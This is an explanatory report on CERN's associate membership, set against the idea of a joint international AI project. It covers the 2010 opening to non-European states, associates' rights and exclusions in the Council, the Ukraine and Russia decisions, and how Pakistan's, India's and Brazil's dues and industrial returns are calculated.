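# Associate membership of CERN for Pakistan, India and Brazil, and whether it could serve a joint AI project

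## What is CERN, and why did it open to countries outside Europe?

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory on the French-Swiss border near Geneva. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, and 25 states run it today. Eleven more countries, including Pakistan, India and Brazil, are Associate Member States, which pay a reduced contribution and sit in CERN's governing body, the Council, without a vote. That status dates from 2010. Until then, the Council reserved membership for European countries.

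Physicists at CERN study the basic constituents of matter. They use accelerators to bring beams of particles close to the speed of light, make the beams collide, and record the results with detectors. CERN's largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), started up in September 2008. CERN describes it as a 27-kilometre ring of superconducting magnets in which the beams meet at four points, each with its own detector. In 2012 physicists used the LHC to discover the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted in the 1960s.

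Most of the scientists who work on these experiments are not CERN employees. At the end of 2023 the laboratory had 2,666 staff and 12,370 "users", who are visiting researchers from universities and institutes. Emmanuel Tsesmelis, who heads CERN's relations with associates and non-members, gives these figures in *CERN International Relations Update* (2024). CERN spends much of its budget on accelerators and covers only part of the cost of the experiments. National funding agencies from member and non-member countries pay for the rest. So a country could have hundreds of physicists working on LHC data without having joined CERN.

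### Who pays and who decides

The Member States' contributions for 2026 total CHF 1.232 billion, according to CERN's *Member States' Contributions*. Germany pays 20% of that, the United Kingdom 15%, France 13% and Italy just under 10%. The other 21 countries pay the remaining 42%, with Estonia paying the least, at 0.17%. Contributions are based on national income, averaged over three years, but each Member State has one vote regardless of how much it pays. Most decisions need only a simple majority, though the Council tries to get as close to unanimity as it can, according to CERN's *Our Governance*.

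These rules come from a treaty, CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which the members last amended in 1971. Article II confines the laboratory to research of a "pure scientific and fundamental character". It also says that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Under Article III, the Member States help one another exchange people and technical information, but no state has to share anything if it considers doing so contrary to its security.

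Under Article VII, a state that joins later must make a special contribution towards equipment the other members have already bought, and this money reduces the older members' dues. A large, poor country that became a full member would therefore pay an entry charge as well as a full yearly share.

CERN's founding treaty left unclear whether countries outside Europe could join. Article II speaks of collaboration "among European States", while Article III lets the Council admit "other States" by unanimous decision, without specifying where they must be. According to the laboratory's magazine, CERN Courier (2014), the provisional council could not agree in the early 1950s on members from outside Europe, so the drafters chose wording that left the matter for later. Later Councils returned to it several times and each time read the treaty narrowly.

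### The forms of participation

Countries can now be linked to CERN in five ways. The table lists them from loosest to closest, using definitions from CERN and from *CERN's Enlargement Policy* (Tsesmelis, 2017). The percentages are shares of a country's theoretical contribution, which is what it would pay each year as a full member.

| Form | What the country commits | Place in the Council |
|---|---|---|
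| Cooperation agreement | Money or equipment, project by project | None |
| Observer | A large contribution to a major CERN project | Attends some meetings and may speak; no vote |
| Associate Member State | At least 10%, every year | Attends all but closed sessions; no vote |
| Associate in the pre-stage to membership | At least 25% at first, then rising | As above, and also attends sessions on European strategy |
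| Member State | The full contribution | Attends everything; one vote |

Countries usually start working with CERN by signing a cooperation agreement. CERN had 48 of these agreements in May 2025 (Warakaulle, 2025, *Geographical enlargement*), and the partners include China, Canada, South Korea and Iran. The agreement provides only a legal framework. Protocols set out the particular projects, and for each large experiment the institutes and their funding agencies sign a memorandum listing the money and equipment each will contribute.

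A country that wants full membership must first spend at least two years, and normally no more than five, in the pre-stage, while the Council assesses whether its physics community can carry the cost. Some countries do not go on to full membership. Cyprus applied for it in June 2009 and entered the pre-stage in April 2016. The CERN Council's *Council Resolution on the Admission of the Republic of Cyprus* (2025) records that a task force visited in 2022 and found that Cyprus had met its obligations, but that its community of physicists needed to grow and needed more funding before full membership would be in the interest of both sides. Cyprus asked instead to become an ordinary associate, a status with no time limit, and the Council agreed.

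### The decision of June 2010

In the 1990s, CERN considered creating an associate status that would let states outside Europe take part in the LHC project. A committee of the Council dropped the idea in 1995 because separate agreements with the United States, Japan, Russia and others seemed a better way to involve them. The Council created an associate status for non-European states in 2002, then replaced it with the present one in 2010.

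On 17 June 2010 the Council unanimously adopted the main proposals of a working group that had been studying enlargement since 2008. The resolution, printed in the CERN Council's *Hundred and Fifty-Fifth Session of Council* (2010), opened full membership and a new associate status to all states "irrespective of their geographical location". It also said that Observer status for states would be phased out. India was an Observer at the time, along with Israel, Japan, Russia, Turkey and the United States, so each of them would need another arrangement.

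To become an associate, a country needs the Council to approve its admission by consensus and must sign an agreement with CERN based on a standard model. The consensus rule is close in effect to the unanimity that the Convention requires for full members, so any one Member State that objects firmly enough can probably keep a country out. This is so even though an associate has no vote and pays only about a tenth of what full membership would cost.

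CERN's leaders gave rather general reasons on the day. In CERN Courier's *CERN Council opens the door to greater integration* (2010), Michel Spiro, then president of the Council, spoke of the increasing globalisation of particle physics. Rolf Heuer, the director-general, said the change would help CERN take a proper part in the next big machines, even if another continent hosted them. More concrete explanations came four years later.

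One of them concerned the countries that were already using the laboratory. Physicists had long worked under an understanding of mutual free access. An American could run an experiment on a European accelerator without paying for the accelerator, and a European could do the same in the United States or Japan. This was reasonably fair while those three regions supplied nearly all the machines and physicists. Rüdiger Voss, then the laboratory's head of international relations, explained in *A European laboratory for a global project* (2014) how this balance was lost. The United States never completed the Superconducting Super Collider, a planned giant accelerator, and closed other major facilities, while new communities of physicists appeared in Asia, Latin America and Africa. By 2014, 39% of CERN's users came from non-member states. Voss expected the open-door policy to continue but asked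 whether it was "sustainable".

The total number of CERN users also grew, from just over 6,000 in 2004 to almost 11,000 ten years later, and non-member states accounted for more of the increase than member states did. North Americans were the largest group from non-member states, but the notable growth rates were in Asia and Latin America.

The other explanation, which CERN Courier called the more important, was the accelerator that would follow the LHC. The LHC experiments were global, but the accelerator was about 90% European. Countries outside Europe had supplied the remaining tenth, mostly as equipment rather than cash. Even with this help, the member states had struggled to get the LHC approved and built. CERN was studying two possible successors, the Compact Linear Collider and the much larger Future Circular Collider. Neither had a price yet, but CERN Courier still called it "inconceivable"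 that the Council could approve and build either one with the membership and funding structures that had produced the LHC.

Associate members can contribute only a small part of the money needed to build a collider. Together they pay about CHF 44 million in 2026, less than 4% of what the Member States pay. The status makes more sense as a first step. The same article described it as a way in for emerging countries that could not afford the full price in the foreseeable future. A country that joins at the lower price may slowly build up its physics, its industry and its political interest in CERN until it can contribute more. The laboratory came to present the policy in roughly this way. CERN Courier's *Unity through global science* (2017) says that enlargement was never an aim in itself, and that the focus was on countries that could bring scientific and technological expertise.

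CERN had worked by consensus among governments that mostly shared the same habits, but in 2014 the magazine doubted that every obvious candidate would share them. It expected the main difficulty to be admitting more countries without losing that way of working.

### The 2019 review and the present associates

The Council reviewed the policy after nine years. On 26 September 2019, it approved a second working group's conclusions (CERN Council, *Hundred and Ninety-Fourth Session of the Council*, 2019), which changed the terms for both associates and Observers.

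Associates' yearly payments came to depend partly on use. *Ο περί της Συμφωνίας μεταξύ της Κυπριακής Δημοκρατίας και του Ευρωπαϊκού Οργανισμού* (Official Gazette of the Republic of Cyprus, 2026) prints Cyprus's new agreement in full, and the rule appears in the preamble. When CERN and a country negotiate the payment, they now have to consider how many CERN users the country's universities and institutes have, and any facilities in the country that European particle physicists use. A large number of users can raise the payment, but it still cannot fall below the 10% floor. Cyprus, with 14 users at the end of 2023, settled at exactly 10%. The payment is also subject to an absolute minimum, which the Council set at CHF 1 million in 2019 and which has risen since 2020 with an index of CERN's costs.

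In its 2010 resolution, the Council planned to phase out Observer status for states, but after the review it kept the status for countries that make "substantial contributions" to a major project (Tsesmelis, 2019, *News from CERN International Relations*). For the High-Luminosity LHC, an upgrade of the present collider, "substantial" means at least CHF 25 million. These Observers may attend the Council's open business and the restricted items that concern their project, and may speak but not vote. The status lapses when the project ends, unless the country has paid into another one. The United States qualified in September 2020 (Tsesmelis, 2020, *Updates from CERN International Relations*), and Japan followed in September 2024. Russia was also an Observer until the Council suspended its status in March 2022.

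The reversal reflected the fact that the countries that use CERN most from outside had not become associates. In the review, the management was asked to seek a "fair share" of running costs from heavy users for which neither kind of membership was appropriate. At the end of 2023 the United States alone had 2,007 users at CERN, while the eight ordinary associates of the time had 541 between them. India had the most of any associate, with 145, but China, Japan, Canada and South Korea each had more. If the purpose in 2010 was to tie the countries that already used the laboratory more closely to CERN, associate membership has achieved only a small part of it, and CERN still relies mainly on the older arrangements of Observer status and cooperation agreements.

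CERN's *Our Member States* lists eleven current associates: Brazil, Chile, Croatia, Cyprus, India, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Pakistan, Türkiye and Ukraine. Türkiye was the first to hold ordinary associate status, in May 2015. Ireland and Chile are the newest, apart from Cyprus, which has changed categories. Ireland signed its agreement on 8 May 2025. Chile had worked with CERN under a cooperation agreement since 2004 and applied for associate status in August 2023, and the Council voted to admit it 19 months later, according to the *Council Resolution on the Admission of the Republic of Chile* (2025).

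The policy of geographical enlargement has brought in few countries from outside Europe. More than half of the associate members are European countries that the old rules would not have excluded. Israel, which joined in 2014, is still the only full member outside Europe. Pakistan, India, Brazil and Chile are the associates that clearly needed the 2010 rule change to join.

### The link to AI

A joint AI project is a proposed organisation through which several states would jointly fund and govern the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Its proponents often call it a "CERN for AI" because CERN is a working example of governments pooling money for equipment too costly for most of them alone, and sharing the results. CERN's *Bring nations together* lists other organisations that followed its model, including European ones in fields from astronomy to biology, and SESAME,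 a laboratory in Jordan whose founder members include both Israel and the Palestinian Authority.

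## What can an associate member do, and what is withheld?

An associate's representatives can attend and speak at most meetings of the CERN Council, but they cannot vote there or in the Council's committees. Public announcements can give a different impression. When Croatia joined in 2019, the European Physical Society's *Croatia becomes an Associate Member of CERN* (2019) said that the country "will have a seat in the CERN Council", which most people would assume includes a vote. Estonia, which had been an associate in the pre-stage, got its vote only when it became a full member, according to Research Professional News' *Estonia becomes Cern's 24th member state* (2024).

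The details are in the agreement each associate signs with CERN, which is based on standard terms that the Council reviewed in December 2019. Brazil signed on 3 March 2022 and Cyprus on 22 August 2025, and the two texts match almost article for article. Brazil's is in Portuguese in the Senado Federal's *Acordo entre a República Federativa do Brasil e a Organização Europeia para a Pesquisa Nuclear* (2023), and Cyprus's is in English in the Official Gazette of the Republic of Cyprus. Pakistan and India joined before the 2019 review, so their agreements may differ in places, but the main rights Tsesmelis listed in 2017, the year India joined, were much the same.

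### The terms, article by article

Under Article I of the agreement, the country accepts CERN's rules and "the decisions of its organs." These include decisions of the Council, CERN's chief organ, where an associate has no vote.

Article II sets out the rights, beginning with participation in CERN's scientific, training and education programmes. This was hardly new for Brazil, whose physicists had worked with CERN under a 2006 cooperation agreement. The main additions were a seat at the CERN Council, eligibility for CERN jobs and the right to bid for its contracts.

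Brazil can send representatives to every Council session except closed meetings, and they can ask to speak. They can do the same in the Finance Committee, which advises the Council on money and approves contract awards. Associates also have a small additional right in that committee. When it votes on a recommendation to the Council, the secretariat records any opinion an associate has expressed and passes it on with the recommendation, "for information". The Council does not have to respond. In the Scientific Policy Committee, which advises on research priorities, an associate's representative is only an observer.

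CERN can hire nationals of an associate member as staff on limited-duration contracts, but not for permanent posts. They can also come as graduates, students or visiting researchers. The country's firms may bid for CERN contracts, and its government can appoint an industrial liaison officer to keep them in touch with the laboratory. In principle, the jobs and contracts together should not be worth more than the country pays CERN that year. CERN does not guarantee that they will reach this ceiling.

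Article III requires the country, besides paying, to join the protocol on CERN's privileges and immunities without reservations and within 12 months of signing. These include exemption from value-added tax and immunity from national courts, according to Favre's *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN*.

The country must also accept a review, normally every five years, of whether it still qualifies for associate status. The Council sets up a task force, the government submits a file of information, and the task force visits the country to check it. The government can comment on the task force's report before it goes to the Council. The Convention does not require a comparable review of full members.

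### Leaving, and failing to pay

The Council ends a country's associate status when the country asks. The exit takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the country gave notice. A country that gave notice in January 2027 would remain an associate, and keep paying, until the end of 2028, unless CERN agreed to release it sooner.

The Council can end a country's associate membership if the country no longer meets the criteria or is in "material default" of its obligations. The Council chooses the date, and the agreement does not guarantee any notice. Either side can take a dispute about the agreement to an international arbitration tribunal, which gives the country some protection.

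The two agreements differ mainly in their rules on unpaid dues. Brazil's annex, in the Senado Federal's *Arranjo para a implementação do teto para nomeação de pessoal*, makes suspension automatic. If Brazil has not paid all of the previous year's contribution by the time CERN publishes its annual progress report, it loses its rights of participation until it pays. Cyprus has softer terms, under which the Council "reserves the right" to take whatever measures it thinks appropriate, including suspension, once the debt reaches a full year's contribution.

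The change may have come out of a Finance Committee discussion on 26 March 2025. The agenda, in CERN's *Finance Committee* (2025), allots 25 minutes to "possible measures in the event of contribution arrears" by associates. The committee held that discussion in closed session, so the associates had no right to hear it.

Full members get more time to pay than associates. A Member State loses its vote only when its unpaid contributions exceed the total due for the current year and the year before, and the Council can restore the vote if the country fell behind for reasons beyond its control. A full member that is 18 months in arrears can still vote on the budget, while an associate with the same record may have lost all its entitlements.

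### How the full members vote

Each Member State has one vote, however much it pays. The majority required depends on the subject. The list below gives the majorities set by the Convention and by the Council's rules of procedure, last revised in June 2023 (CERN, 2023). Abstentions do not count where the rule refers to members "voting".

| Decision | Majority | Votes needed if all 25 members vote |
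|---|---|---|
| Admit a full member; amend the Convention | All Member States | 25 |
| Start a new programme; appoint or dismiss the director-general; set the scale of contributions; grant Observer status; conclude a cooperation agreement | Two-thirds of all Member States | 17 |
| Adopt the budget | Two-thirds of Member States present and voting | 17 |
| Admit an associate | Consensus | No vote; no member objects |
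| Matters with no special rule | More than half of Member States present and voting | 13 |

The rules define consensus as general support among the Member States, without a vote, "and with no Member State having voiced an objection". One voiced objection from a full member is therefore enough to stop the admission of an associate. If an existing associate such as India were in the room and objected, the Council could still record a consensus.

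Member States also control the procedure. Only a Member State or the president of the Council can propose an amendment, and a Member State has to second it before the Council votes. An associate that wants to change a proposal therefore has to persuade others to propose and second the change. Only Member States can move to postpone an item or send a proposal back. Any five of them can call an extraordinary session, and any two can demand a secret ballot.

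Members' contributions carry some formal weight in the Finance Committee. Under its terms of reference (CERN, 2022), the committee can recommend a budget only with the support of members that supply at least 70% of the contributions of those present and at least 51% of all members' contributions. An abstention counts against the proposal. Germany and the United Kingdom together pay 35%, so they could block a favourable recommendation even if the other 23 members supported the budget. They could probably only delay the budget, because after a second failure in the committee the Council may vote on it anyway.

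Associates' payments do not count towards either threshold. Countries in the pre-stage to full membership can join in the committee's informal straw votes, but Brazil, India and Pakistan cannot.

### What happens in closed session

The CERN Council holds open, restricted and closed sessions. Anyone may attend the open sessions. The restricted sessions are for members, associates and CERN's managers, and an Observer such as the United States may join only for items the Council has agreed. Closed sessions are for the members' delegates, the director-general and a few committee chairs. The president can invite other people, but associates have no right to attend.

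In restricted sessions, associates hear discussions of the budget, the staff rules, the state of the accelerators and the plans for the next collider. They receive the papers for these items, normally two weeks ahead, and many of those papers never become public. The 2023 rules list associates as standing invitees when the Council discusses the European strategy for particle physics in open or restricted session, although countries in the pre-stage have the stronger position of regular attendees.

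The Council handles countries' status and senior appointments in closed session. In March 2023 it met in closed session to revise its procedure for choosing the director-general. In a closed session in September 2024, it heard that Lithuania still met the criteria for an associate, granted Observer status to Japan and elected the Council's next president, according to CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Eighteenth Session of the Council* (2024). It also adopted its resolution on Chile's admission in closed session, in March 2025. Associates therefore have no say in who runs the laboratory, which other countries join it, or whether they themselves have passed their review.

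CERN opened to new partners in 2010 in the hope that they would one day help pay for a future flagship machine. Yet in December 2023 the Council used a closed session to approve a working group's report on how to govern such a project, though it agreed to publish the key considerations. An associate can usually learn what the Council concluded in closed sessions but not how it reached those conclusions, because the minutes record only conclusions unless the Council decides otherwise.

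### Ukraine and the decisions on Russia

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, Ukraine had been an associate member of CERN since 2016. Russia was an Observer at the time, and about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Ukraine had no vote, but it had strong reason to speak up.

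At an extraordinary session on 8 March, the Council suspended Russia's Observer status, ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutes and promised support for Ukrainian scientists. The full resolution is in CERN's *Two Hundred and Sixth Session of the Council* (2022). The European Physical Society's *CERN Council takes further measures in response to the invasion of Ukraine* (2022) reported that on 25 March the members also withdrew CERN scientists from the scientific committees of Russian and Belarusian institutions, called off joint events and stopped giving new people from those institutions the contracts under which visiting researchers work at CERN.

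CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia was due to renew automatically for another five years in December 2024 unless one side gave notice. According to CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022), the Council declared in June 2022 that it intended to let the agreement end. It confirmed this in December 2023. Cooperation with Belarus stopped on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November, the dates given in CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Fourteenth Session of the Council* (2023).

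Ukrainian scientists had pressed CERN to break with Russia, and one news report, *Large Hadron Collider's operator will end cooperation with Russia in 2024*, says that CERN took the first measures "at the urging of Ukrainian physicists". Ukraine's seat in the Council probably had little to do with it. The Council settled the matter in closed session on 8 March 2022, again in June and again in December 2023, and Ukraine had no right to attend those meetings. The Council's president may have invited Ukraine's representative, but the published conclusions would not show it.

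The member governments would probably have acted much the same way even if Ukraine had never joined CERN. A week before the first decision, all 23 had voted at the United Nations to deplore the invasion.

A better test came in June 2024, when Ukraine and some full members seem to have wanted different things. CERN has worked since 1957 with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, north of Moscow. JINR is an international organisation with 16 member countries, so the end of the agreement with Russia did not affect it. But nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its employees come from Russia, according to public records cited by Physics Today, and several hundred of the 1,000 scientists from Russia belonged to JINR.

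Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's representative to the CERN Council, had also represented his country at JINR for more than two decades. On 5 June he warned in The Times that the link gave Russian spies a way to reach the latest science, and urged the Council to vote against renewal, as Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) recounts. Eight days later Vladimir Putin visited JINR for a meeting on defence and security, according to Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on an LHC experiment.

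The Council still kept the agreement. Gianotti, then director-general, reported that JINR's participation would continue and that the March 2022 measures would stay in force. Those measures allow existing work to continue, but they bar new joint projects between CERN and JINR and limit participation to scientists who were already involved.

So in the one case where Ukraine's public position clearly differed from the outcome, having a voice was not enough to change it. The voting rule may also have worked against Ukraine. The June 2022 resolution on Russia needed the support of two-thirds of all Member States. If the same rule applied to the JINR agreement, eight of the 23 members at the time could have saved it by not voting to end it. Even with a vote, Ukraine would have had only a slightly better chance of ending the agreement.

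Before that decision, the physicist Andrei Rostovtsev told T-invariant, a news site on Russian science, that Council members would vote as their governments advised. He belonged to Science4Peace, a group of scientists who wanted to keep the ties, so he was not neutral. If he was right, a speech in the Council would come late in the decision, and an associate would do better to lobby member states' foreign and science ministries.

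During the war, the CERN Council waived Ukraine's entire contribution for 2023, and the full members covered the gap in proportion to their shares, according to CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Eleventh Session of the Council* (2023). CERN's *Resolutions of Council, Committee of Council, Finance Committee, Scientific Committee and ECFA* lists a separate resolution on Ukraine's contribution for every year from 2022 to 2025. Ukraine could not have secured the 2023 waiver even with a vote. The members also made that decision in closed session, so Ukraine was relying on their goodwill more than on any right it had as an associate.

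### The debate on energy costs

CERN's accelerators use a great deal of electricity, and the rise in prices in 2022 severely strained its budget. CERN's own cost index rose by 8.87% for 2023, but an existing rule limited the yearly increase in members' contributions to 2%. CERN's managers proposed several measures, including extra payments by the states.

The Council discussed the package in December 2022 in restricted session, so the associates were present. CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Tenth Session of the Council* (2022) records that representatives of the Member and Associate Member States expressed "a wide variety of preliminary positions" on whether to pay more and when. The managers agreed to provide more information later. The Council approved one measure at that session, a 2.5% levy on staff salaries for 2023, in return for which staff received five extra days of leave.

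The Council did not settle the states' part until June 2023, when it approved an additional contribution of CHF 73.8 million from members and associates together, according to CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Twelfth Session of the Council* (2023). The associates had to help pay, although only full members could vote on the decision.

Associates clearly took part in this debate, but it is hard to tell whether they changed anything, because the public summary does not separate the views of individual countries. The doubts that delayed the decision may have come from full members alone. Full members' views also seem to have mattered most at first. Before the December session, the president of the Council held direct talks about the package with each of the 23 Member State delegations, but his report mentions no such talks with associates. By March 2023 he was reporting many contacts with both members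 and associates, which may mean that associates got more attention once full members needed their money.

Associate members have no vote, but the ordinary formula for dues gives them some indirect protection against increases. Brazil pays 10% of what it would pay as a full member, so its dues rise when full members raise their own. Under this formula, a majority of full members that wanted more money from associates would have to charge itself far more, and full members have an interest in keeping their own costs down.

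### Influence without a seat: the United States

The United States, as an Observer, has a weaker formal position at CERN than Brazil, an associate member, but few people there would call Brazil more influential.

American laboratories are building and testing some of the magnets that will focus the beams at the collision points of the High-Luminosity LHC. CERN needs these magnets to arrive and work, and its Council receives reports on them. More than 2,000 CERN users come from American institutions, and they can lead experiments. In late 2024, the spokesperson-elect of ATLAS, one of the two largest LHC collaborations, was Stéphane Willocq of the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

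The Council appoints members of the Scientific Policy Committee as individual scientists, so an American can belong to it even though the United States is only an Observer. In September 2024, for example, the Council appointed David Gross, of a theoretical physics institute in Santa Barbara, California, as a full member. Brazil's government pays dues every year, but it only has the right to send someone to watch the committee's meetings.

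This American influence comes from equipment that CERN needs and from the number and standing of American physicists, and does not depend on a place in the Council. India has less than a tenth as many users, and no change in its formal status would make up that difference.

A country that contributes substantial money and people can expect to be heard on how to build a detector, but those contributions may not protect its place at CERN if its government invades a neighbour. Russia had about 1,000 scientists at CERN and had promised equipment worth CHF 50 million for the upgrades, plus CHF 2.3 million a year towards running the experiments. The Council still ended the relationship over the invasion of Ukraine, and CERN and its partners had to find replacements.

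### Token seat or useful voice?

On paper, there is a fairly strong case that the seat is a token one. An associate cannot vote, propose an amendment or break a consensus, and it cannot attend when the Council discusses its most political business. Its right to have an opinion recorded in the Finance Committee also looks weak, because the Council receives that opinion only for information. Full members can ignore an associate's arguments without consequence.

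People who value the seat would reply that CERN seldom decides by counting votes. The Finance Committee's terms of reference require it to strive for consensus, and the rules of procedure ask everyone in the Council to help build it. Most decisions in restricted session at the December 2022 meeting were unanimous. Delegates in such a body do much of their work in discussion, and associates take part in it. A well-prepared delegate from a small contributing country might point out a flaw in a proposal and see the managers correct it before a vote.

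This argument is sound but limited. A consensus-seeking body listens to a reluctant member partly because that member could hold up a decision. An associate cannot do this, so its influence depends on the quality of its arguments and on whether a full member takes them up. That may be enough on a technical or financial question, where the members have no fixed position and a good argument can win. It was not enough on JINR, where governments had already decided or were about to.

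Attending meetings is useful even to an associate that never votes or changes a decision. Its officials see the draft budget and medium-term plan early, learn what CERN intends to build and buy, and meet the managers and other delegations several times a year. This can help a country that hopes to win contracts or become a full member.

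## What do the three countries pay, and how much comes back?

In 2026 India pays CERN CHF 18.9 million, Brazil CHF 11.0 million and Pakistan CHF 2.0 million. Together that is about 2.6% of what the 25 Member States pay. CERN can buy from firms in the three countries and employ their citizens, but in principle only up to the value of each country's dues. Pakistan reached that limit in 2024 and again in 2026. Indian and Brazilian firms, however, win a smaller share of CERN's contracts than their governments contribute to its budget.

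### How CERN sets the dues

An associate member pays at least 10% of full dues, and never less than about CHF 1 million. The second minimum affects only the smallest payers, such as Croatia and Lithuania. For India, Brazil and Pakistan, 10% of full dues is more than that.

The table gives the three countries' dues in millions of Swiss francs, from CERN's scales of contributions for 2025 and 2026. Each country would pay roughly ten times as much as a full member.

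| Country | Dues in 2025 | Dues in 2026 | 2026 dues times ten | Member State paying a similar sum in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 18.3 | 18.9 | 189 | United Kingdom (186) |
| Brazil | 10.2 | 11.0 | 110 | Italy (119) |
| Pakistan | 2.1 | 2.0 | 20 | Romania (18) |

This sum works only if each country pays exactly 10%. Brazil's agreement, printed in Diário Oficial da União's *Decreto 11943* (2024), sets this rate. The evidence for India and Pakistan is weaker. Mele (2024), in *Kicking-off Brazil’s status as a CERN Associate Member State*, says that members and associates share the budget according to the size of their economies, with a "90% discount" for associates. Mele is a senior adviser on international relations at CERN, so this is probably right as a general rule, but the statement comes from a slide rather than a treaty.

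If the rate is 10% for all three, India's full dues would be slightly higher than the United Kingdom's and second only to Germany's. Contributions depend on a country's total income, not its income per person, so a poor country with a very large population owes a very large amount. Full dues from the three countries would be about CHF 319 million, a quarter of what all the members pay today. The Council could use that money to enlarge the budget or to lower everyone else's dues.

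India pays about CHF 170 million a year less as an associate member than it would as a full member. Full membership would give it one vote among 26 and remove the limit on its contracts and jobs, but a finance ministry seems unlikely to pay that much more for these benefits.

Estonia, a full member, pays CHF 2.07 million in 2026, almost the same as Pakistan. Unlike Pakistan, it has a vote and no limit on the CERN contracts its firms can win. Pakistan saves about CHF 18 million a year compared with full membership, but it gets less for each franc than Estonia does.

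Each country's dues also change with its economy. The Hindu put India's yearly cost at CHF 11.5 million when the country signed its agreement in 2016, and the dues have since risen by nearly two-thirds. Brazil's dues rose by 7% between 2025 and 2026, while Pakistan's fell by 2%. Brazil became an associate member on 13 March 2024, but the first year's charge runs from the start of the quarter in which a country joins, so it owed the full CHF 10.4 million for 2024.

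### How the ceiling works

An annex to each agreement sets out how CERN applies the ceiling on jobs and contracts. In the English version, printed in the Official Gazette of the Republic of Cyprus, the method has four steps:

1. CERN takes the country's dues for the financial year as the ceiling.
2. It adds up its purchases from the country, counting both what it has paid that year and what it has committed itself to pay. It uses the same method as for full members' industrial return, which leaves out anything that outside money pays for.
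3. It adds the cost of the country's nationals whom it pays from its own budget. These are staff, graduates, students, and visiting scientists who receive a living allowance from CERN.
4. It compares the total with the dues throughout the year. When the total approaches, reaches or passes the dues, CERN has to take corrective measures. It may stop the country's firms from bidding and its nationals from being considered for posts until the total falls below the dues again.

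Existing contracts and jobs continue during a suspension, and the country's firms and nationals can still compete for tenders and vacancies that CERN has already published. Physicists whose own universities pay them do not count towards the ceiling, so a country can send as many of them as it can afford.

Salaries can quickly use up a small ceiling. According to Mele, CERN spends about 56% of a CHF 1.2 billion budget on employees, and it had about 3,700 staff, fellows and graduates at the end of 2023, which works out to roughly CHF 180,000 a person. At this average, eleven Pakistani employees would use up all of Pakistan's dues for 2026, leaving nothing for purchases from Pakistani firms. Recent graduates and students presumably cost less, so it would take more than eleven people to reach the ceiling, but not so many more that there would be much room for industry.

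Jobs and contracts therefore draw on the same allowance. If a government persuades more of its young engineers to apply to CERN, the country's manufacturers may receive fewer orders.

### What the return coefficient measures

CERN uses a separate measure, the return coefficient, to judge whether a country gets its share of contracts. The coefficient is the country's percentage share of CERN's supply contracts divided by its percentage share of the contributions, over four calendar years. CERN calls a country "well balanced" at 1 or above and "poorly balanced" below 1. Its procurement staff also call countries below 0.4 "very poorly balanced".

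CERN's *Annual Procurement Report 2025* lists what the calculation leaves out: long-running services on the CERN site, utilities such as electricity, purchases made with outside money, goods from non-member countries, and orders below CHF 2,000. On-site services have their own coefficient, with a target of only 0.4. The country of origin for goods is where they are made or last substantially transformed, so a machine that an Indian-owned company builds in Germany counts as German.

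India, for example, pays CHF 18.9 million in 2026, which is 1.48% of the total of about CHF 1,276 million from members and associates. CERN spent about CHF 296 million on supplies in 2025. If it spent the same again, India would need sales of CHF 4.4 million, or 1.48% of that spending, for a coefficient of 1. Sales of CHF 2.2 million would give a coefficient of 0.5.

A coefficient of 1 therefore means that a country gets about 23 centimes in supply contracts for each franc of dues, not that it gets all its money back. At that coefficient, supply contracts would use less than a quarter of India's ceiling, and jobs or on-site services would have to fill the rest.

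The reason is that supply contracts are a fairly small part of what CERN spends. In *Considerations on Holistic View of Return*, Hartley, who heads CERN's procurement department, put them at 22% of the budget in 2023, including civil engineering. That was CHF 269 million, compared with CHF 134 million for industrial services and CHF 78 million for utilities. Hartley also pointed out that other returns, such as training and scientific benefits, are hard to compare on one scale because countries value them so differently.

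### The record so far

India's coefficient rose from a very low 0.17 to 0.39 when CERN updated the figures to cover 2019 to 2022, according to *Report on Procurement during the period 1 January to 31 December 2022* (Unnervik, 2023). For 2022 alone, it was 0.91. Pakistan's coefficient for 2019 to 2022 was 0.56.

Neither country's figure was far from those of some rich European members. The United Kingdom and Norway were both at 0.41, and Israel was at 0.21. Switzerland was at 5.06. At that level, Swiss firms' supply contracts alone were probably worth about as much as the Swiss government paid in.

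CERN's *Guidelines for Limited Tendering* puts India's return at 0.53 for 2020 to 2023. In the latest four-year period, which ended in 2025, India's return must have been between 0.4 and 1, because only Norway and Israel were below 0.4 and CERN still classes India as poorly balanced. CERN could not yet calculate an average for Brazil, which had been an associate for less than two years.

CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists India and Brazil as poorly balanced and Pakistan as well balanced for supply contracts from March 2026 to February 2027. Pakistan's label is misleading because CERN automatically counts an associate as well balanced once it reaches its ceiling, whatever its firms have sold. CERN's *Group meeting (March 2024)* (2024) explains this rule by the "impossibility of placing any order" with a country that has reached its ceiling.

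Pakistan had also reached its ceiling by 19 March 2024, when Lara (2024), CERN's head of procurement, told industrial liaison officers in *Report on Procurement for 2023* that CERN would place no new contracts with Pakistan or Ukraine for the rest of the year. Lara also mentioned associates reaching their ceilings when explaining why CERN was on course to have no more than three very poorly balanced countries by 2025. A country that reaches its ceiling can therefore help CERN meet its target for fair returns, even though it cannot win new contracts.

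At a coefficient of 0.56, supply contracts would take up only about an eighth of Pakistan's dues. Unless Pakistani firms sold far more in 2023 and 2024 than before, pay for Pakistani staff, graduates and students probably used up most of the ceiling. CERN already knew that an associate could reach its ceiling. A year earlier, Unnervik had listed "difficulties" with associates whose jobs and contracts together add up to their contribution.

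### Help for countries with low returns

CERN normally gives a supply contract to the cheapest qualified bidder, but for contracts above CHF 100,000 it applies its alignment rule. If the cheapest bid comes from a well-balanced country, CERN turns to the two cheapest bidders from poorly balanced countries whose prices are within 20% of it. The lower bidder of the two wins the contract if it matches the cheapest price. If it refuses, the other gets the same chance. The details are in CERN's *Selection and Adjudication Criteria for Supply Contracts* (2025).

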